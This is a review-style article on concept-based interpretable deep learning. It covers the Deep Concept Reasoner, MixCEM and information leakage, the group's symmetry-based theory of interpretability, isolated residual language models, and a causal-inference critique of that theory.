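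Their answer was the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), on which Barbiero, Ciravegna, Giannini and Marra are listed as equal contributors. It uses the vectors only to construct a logic rule for each input, then applies the rule to the concepts' truth values, which people can understand. For each class, one small network determines a concept's role from its vector, where 1 means that the rule requires the concept and 0 that it requires the concept's absence. A second network determines whether the concept is relevant.

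The paper's example is a banana that is soft and yellow but not round:

| Concept | Truth value | Role | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (ignored) |
| Round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (absent, as required) |
| Yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (present, as required) |

The rule is "banana ↔ ¬round ∧ yellow". All three results are 1, so the answer is "banana". An irrelevant concept always gets 1 because that value leaves an "and" unchanged.

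In practice, truth values lie between 0 and 1, so DCR uses fuzzy logic, in which "and" takes the smallest value, "or" takes the largest and "not" subtracts from 1. If the fruit scores 0.1 for round and 0.8 for yellow, "not round" scores 0.9 and "yellow" scores 0.8, so "banana" scores 0.8. These operations let the whole model learn by the usual training methods.

On the hardest datasets, DCR beat interpretable models such as decision trees by up to about 25% on a standard measure of classification quality. It also learned to add two handwritten digits with 97.4% accuracy, without labels for the digits. Four systems given the rules of addition in advance scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. DCR learned, for example, that a sum of 17 requires a 9 and an 8 in either order.

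Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the class-level rules DCR assembles with the LEN method may not match the model's exact reasoning, and that rules can grow long when classes differ in many concepts. The Dot dataset shows a more basic limit. Two of its examples can have identical concepts and different labels, so no fixed rule over the concepts can classify both correctly. Yet DCR made some of its largest gains on Dot. It can classify both examples correctly only by giving them different rules, and the networks that choose the rules work from the vectors. DCR makes the last step of the decision readable, but leaked information can still determine which rule the model applies. Concept-Based Memory Reasoning, the group's 2024 model with a fixed rulebook, has a similar weakness.

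Yibo Yang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology adapted CEM and DCR to text. *CLMN* (Yang, 2025) uses the CEM mixture to represent concepts such as food and noise in restaurant reviews, and adds two networks modelled on DCR's. With the language model BERT, the rules alone predicted 65.4% of ratings correctly. CLMN's final answers nearly matched plain BERT's accuracy (69.3% against 69.5%), but CLMN computes them from the text and the concept vectors, without the rules. Its published rule formula also omits the concepts' truth values, which were the point of DCR's design.

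### Limiting leakage or accepting it

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, the group's next reply, dealt with unfamiliar inputs. It points out that a CEM computes both of a concept's vectors from the picture, so noise in the picture may distort both. If it does, a person who corrects the concept only selects a distorted vector. A plain CBM does not have this problem, because a corrected score is always exactly 0 or 1.

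The proposed model, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every picture, and a part computed from the picture. For the "true" vector, the formula is:

cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *H*(p̂ᵢ)) rᵢ⁺(*x*)

Here c̄ᵢ⁺ is the fixed part, rᵢ⁺(*x*) is the part from the picture, and *H* measures the model's uncertainty about the concept. At a probability of 0.5, uncertainty is 1 and the picture's part disappears. At a probability of 0.1, uncertainty is about 0.47, so 53% of that part remains. This helps with unfamiliar pictures, where the model tends to be less certain about concepts. Training also rewards the model for predicting the label from the fixed parts alone, and sometimes removes the picture's part at random.

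On ordinary bird photographs, MixCEM scored 76.5% and the CEM 76.7%. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added speckled noise and then corrected concepts, MixCEM did better than the CEM, by up to about 48% on a dataset of animals with only a tenth of its concepts. Without corrections, both models still did badly on noisy images. In the version of CUB with a quarter of its concepts, corrupting 5% of the pixels reduced MixCEM to 29.7% and the CEM to 24.1%. MixCEM also helps little when a picture is so poor that the expert cannot recognise the concept either. In *V-CEM* (2025), a related approach, a correction replaces the vector with one that does not depend on the picture.

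Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) has since argued, in the single-author paper *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, that much leakage does not need to be removed. He points out that a model with an incomplete list of concepts will be less accurate unless it gets the missing information another way. He calls leakage "benign" if it supplies that information and stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes. To encourage benign leakage, he penalises label errors that remain after all the concepts are set to their true values. He argues that RandInt already does something similar, which would explain why CEMs still respond to corrections even though they leak.

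He tested the penalty on a hybrid CBM with 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled neurons. With the penalty, the model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a CBM with very little leakage, and it now responded well to corrections. He also compared the five bottleneck values that each of these two models weighted most heavily for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, nearly as many as between two training runs of the low-leakage CBM. Without the penalty, 2.0 matched.

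These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. They provide weaker support for the model's explanations, since the extra 26 points of accuracy depend on neurons that nobody can interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would explain no more and make more mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be harmless, but want researchers to find its source before attributing the accuracy to the concepts.

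How much leakage matters depends on the use. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as tumour grade, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. A leaky model might pick up signs of spread and give better recommendations. But the doctor would see only the tumour grade, and correcting it could change the treatment for reasons unrelated to the grade.

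## What do the group's tutorials, workshop, software and theory offer the field?

Barbiero and his co-authors also teach other researchers to build concept-based models and publish software for doing so. Since 2025 they have used most of their teaching to promote a general theory of what makes a model interpretable.

### From a survey of methods to a theory

*Tutorials*, a page on the group's website, lists four tutorials that Barbiero has given with Espinosa Zarlenga since 2025. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2025) gave the first, *Concept-based Interpretable Deep Learning*, at the AAAI conference in Philadelphia on 25 February 2025. The four-hour session surveyed ways to learn concepts from labelled examples, find them without labels, and combine them with logic. It ended with open questions and links to neighbouring topics such as reducing bias.

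The next tutorial, *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, took place at the Neuro-Symbolic AI Summer School in 2025. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga, Jamnik, Marra and Alberto Termine published a paper with the same title that year.

By AAAI 2026 in Singapore, the group's tutorial covered theory before particular model designs. In their slides, Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga allot about 15 minutes to an introduction, 40 to "interpretability symmetries" and 30 to a general scheme for interpretable models. Their first stated aim is to convince people that symmetries are a good way to think about interpretability. They leave out most post hoc methods, including mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks. On one slide, they quote a textbook's prediction that nobody will ever find a universal mathematical definition of interpretability, and label this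 and three looser definitions "informal" and "not actionable".

Newcomers get a single framework for a scattered literature, but the presenters proposed this framework themselves and had changed it substantially by June. *Foundations of Concept-Based Interpretable Deep Learning* (2026) announced a further tutorial for 6 July at the European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence in Vienna, and the group's website lists it among the tutorials they have presented.

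Barbiero was also one of eight organisers of the Human-Interpretable AI workshop at the 2024 KDD conference in Barcelona. The workshop produced a summary paper and a volume of proceedings.

PyTorch Explain was only for Logic Explained Networks, but the newer library, PyC (short for PyTorch Concepts), is for building interpretable networks in general. The Singapore slides show PyC code next to the ideas it implements. Besides the usual correction of a wrong concept, they cover an intervention that gives a concept the same value for every input, regardless of its true value. For example, setting "black wings" to 0 for all photographs, then to 1, and comparing the answers shows how much the model relies on that concept. The PyC team also publishes code for most of the experiments described below, so outsiders can rerun them.

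### Four symmetries, then three

A symmetry is a change that leaves something intact, such as a quarter turn of a square. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research is "ill-posed" because its definitions provide no formal way to test a model and no principles for designing one. They propose defining interpretability by the changes that should leave a model's behaviour or meaning intact.

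This position paper, from January 2026, starts from the familiar idea that a model is interpretable if a user can correctly predict its output. Checking this directly would mean going through every possible input, and even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and his co-authors wrongly put this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, but 10³⁰ images are still too many to check. They therefore add three conditions. The model should discard information irrelevant to the task, which leaves less to check. Its concepts should mean what the user means by them, and it should combine them in a way the user can reason about. Barbiero and his co-authors hypothesise that these conditions, together with predictability, are enough for interpretability.

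*The Standard Interpretable Model* (June 2026), by Barbiero and colleagues, reduces the four symmetries to three. It also replaces the position paper's category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, with geometry and optimisation, which more students know. Each symmetry follows from a premise about what a particular person needs from a model, and the paper uses apples to illustrate the symmetries.

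Concept alignment is based on the premise that a concept has the same meaning for a person and a model. If someone enlarges an apple, a person will judge it bigger, so the model's score for "size" must rise too. Only the direction of the change matters, so the person and the model can use different scales. The position paper treated a concept as a set that an object either belongs to or does not, whereas this version allows one apple to be redder than another.

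Concept dependence means that predictions depend only on the shared concepts. If a model's only concepts are roundness and size, its score for "apple" must stay the same when an apple is turned upside down, because the apple is still as round and as large as before.

A model has a tractable form if it combines concepts in a way the person can follow, so what counts as tractable depends on the person. For someone who reasons linearly, the paper uses an averaging test. If the score for "apple" is 2 when roundness is 0.4 and 4 when roundness is 0.6, it must be 3 when roundness is 0.5. A curved relationship fails this test. With squares, for example, the average of 2² and 4² is 10, but 3² is 9.

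### From symmetries to a model

Each symmetry can serve as a penalty during training. The alignment penalty applies whenever the model and the person rank two apples in opposite orders. The dependence penalty measures how far the directions in which the prediction changes fall outside those in which the concepts change, on a scale from 0 (no violation) to 1. If the person's reasoning is linear in the concepts, the form penalty is the curvature, or second derivative, of the prediction with respect to the concepts.

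The alternative is to choose a structure that cannot break the rule. Barbiero and colleagues compared the two approaches on small artificial problems. When they penalised violations of dependence at a single point, the network behaved well near that point and badly elsewhere, while the structural version behaved well everywhere. In another test, an ordinary network matched people's concept scores most closely on average but got more of their rankings wrong than either alternative. A low concept error, which most papers in this field report, is therefore weak evidence that a concept in the model has the meaning its users give it.

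Building in all three symmetries gives a model of this form:

*f*(*z*) = *F*(*c*₁(*z*), …, *c*ₗ(*z*))

Here *z* is the model's representation of the object, each *c* is a concept score, and *F* is a function the person can follow. This is a concept bottleneck model (CBM) with a restricted label predictor, so the theory is mostly a more principled derivation of Koh and colleagues' 2020 design. It is more useful for diagnosis. For example, a CBM whose label predictor is a large neural network satisfies dependence but fails tractable form for almost all human users.

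The structural guarantee is much weaker for alignment. The method takes pairs of examples that a person has ranked, such as a smaller and a larger apple, and looks for a direction in the model's internal space that runs from the lower to the higher in every pair. The proof covers only the training pairs and assumes that no difference between two examples is a combination of the other differences. That assumption fails when the data include all three comparisons among a small, a medium and a large apple, because the step from small to large is the sum of the other two. The method may still rank the apples correctly, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Barbiero and colleagues describe building in alignment efficiently at scale as an open problem.

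### Tests on existing models

The most practical results come from applying the symmetries to models that other people built. Researchers often use vision-language models, which process both images and text, to produce concept labels instead of writing them by hand. Barbiero and colleagues made a series of increasingly red copies of a handwritten digit and tested whether three of these models (CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2) could rank them by redness. The models' rankings differed from one another in most cases and often from the true order. Swapping the positions of the two images being compared could even change the answers from Moondream2 and Qwen2.

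Moondream2 made the most mistakes, and the team corrected them without retraining the model. They generated reference images in a known order of redness, matched each test image to the nearest reference in Moondream2's internal representation, and used the matches to rank the test images perfectly. The information was evidently in the representation and was lost when the model produced an answer. This was one easy concept on very simple images, but anyone who uses such models to label data could run the same check.

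Another test examined chain-of-thought explanations, the reasoning a language model writes out alongside its answer. For Qwen2.5, violations of concept dependence were consistently above 0.8, so by this measure the prediction was largely independent of the written reasoning. The measure is indirect because it compares small changes inside the model rather than testing whether editing the reasoning would change the answer.

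Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with concepts built in, did far better. It has about 33,000 labelled concepts and 101,000 unlabelled ones. Counting only the 500 or so most active labelled concepts brought the violation below 0.1. But the team excluded the unlabelled concepts from the calculation, so the result does not show how much the complete model relies on them. Five hundred concepts are also too many for a person to check for each word, and the predictions got worse when the researchers kept only the 16 most active.

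### Is the accuracy trade-off an artefact?

Barbiero and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". Their own theory explains why there is usually a trade-off. If *Z* is the representation, *C* the concepts, *Y* the correct answer and *Ŷ* the interpretable model's prediction, then

*I*(*Y*; *Ŷ*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Concepts computed from the representation cannot contain more information about the answer than the representation does, and a prediction computed from the concepts cannot contain more than the concepts do. If the list of concepts is incomplete, something is lost.

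Their solution is a residual, a second channel that carries information to the prediction without passing through the concepts. For the apple, it might carry texture. Hybrid CBMs already had a similar channel, but it tended to dominate the prediction. The June paper sets two conditions to prevent this.

Under isolation, the residual must not affect how the concept part learns. The concept part trains on its own prediction error, and the residual then learns to correct the remaining error without sending any training signal back. Switching the residual off should leave the same model as training the concept part alone.

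Consistency requires the full model to respond to corrections as the concept part does. If setting "round" to 0 lowers the concept part's score for "apple" by 0.5, the full model's score for "apple" must also fall by 0.5. The full model may still answer "apple" if the residual adds 3 points to that score.

The team tested these ideas by training five small language models on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. An automatic process supplied 623 concepts. All five used the same GPT-2-style network, with four layers and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The team measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. Lower is better, and a model that guessed evenly among all 2,000 tokens would score 2,000.

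| Model | Residual | Parameters | Perplexity compared with the opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque language model | Not applicable | 4.21 million | – |
| CBM | None | 4.92 million | More than ten times as high |
| CBM with free residual | No restrictions | 9.78 million | Higher by a small factor |
| Steerling-like model | Training encourages isolation and consistency | 6.07 million | Higher by a small factor |
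| Isolated and consistent model | Isolation built in, consistency encouraged | 6.02 million | About the same |

The claim about the trade-off is based on the last row, which is a real achievement for a model whose concept part stays intact. But that model has 43% more parameters than the opaque model and, more importantly, gets most of its fluency from the residual. By the definition of isolation, switching off the residual leaves only the concept part, and the CBM's results in the table show how poorly concepts alone predict the next token.

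Barbiero and colleagues treat concept dependence as built into the isolated model. This is true of the concept part, but a residual that carries texture can change the full model's prediction while roundness and size stay the same, which the symmetry forbids. Alignment is only a training target in all four concept-based models. The claim that these models match opaque ones "without making any compromise on interpretability" is therefore too strong. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that an opaque channel can restore accuracy without damaging the interpretable part beside it. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of "benign" leakage makes much the same point.

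Another weakness is that the 623 concepts were extracted automatically. The same paper warns that concept labels from pre-trained models can be inconsistent, so people would need to check the concepts before relying on them as explanations. The models also had at most ten million parameters each, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether the approach would work for large language models.

### An objection from causal inference

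The main outside criticism came in February 2026, between the two theory papers. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object that the symmetry approach does not link symmetry violations to concrete failures. They also argue that symmetries chosen to suit people may hide other structure in a model.

They would prefer researchers to state their claims in causal terms. Suppose some of a language model's internal values predict when it will refuse a request. This is only a correlation, because an earlier part of the network might be driving both the values and the refusal. Changing the values and checking whether the model still refuses gives evidence of an effect under the conditions tested. Claiming that a particular change would have prevented a particular failure takes stronger evidence. For each claim, researchers should specify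 the quantity they want to estimate, the changes they can make to the model, and the explanations their evidence doesn't rule out.

The June paper does not cite Joshi and colleagues, but it partly answers the complaint about concrete failures. Barbiero and colleagues note that a model which satisfies concept dependence only on its training data may respond unexpectedly when someone corrects a concept on new data. The models whose output changed when two red images swapped places also failed in a way that any user would notice. But the paper gives no evidence that larger violations predict greater harm, for instance that doctors make worse decisions with a model that scores 0.3 than with one that scores 0.1. Barbiero and colleagues argue correctly that once the premises are fixed, checking whether a model meets them does not require a user study, but finding out whether meeting them helps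 anyone would require studying people, and the paper includes no user study.

The theory does less to address the worry about hidden structure. It defines interpretability relative to one person's vocabulary and leaves everything outside that vocabulary unexplained in the residual. What people can learn about a model therefore depends on the tests they think to run. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

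Their argument also exposes a gap in concept alignment. They note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them without further information. Similarly, if the redder apple in every training pair is also the rounder one, a score that measures roundness will pass the test for "red".

Barbiero and colleagues fairly object that when methods discover a model's own features without supervision, people have to work out afterwards what each one means, and may have to start again with a new version of the model because its features may be entirely different. Whether these methods or models built on predefined concepts are better probably depends on the purpose. A doctor who wants to check a diagnosis against known signs needs a model that uses those signs, while someone looking for unexpected behaviour cannot list the relevant concepts in advance.
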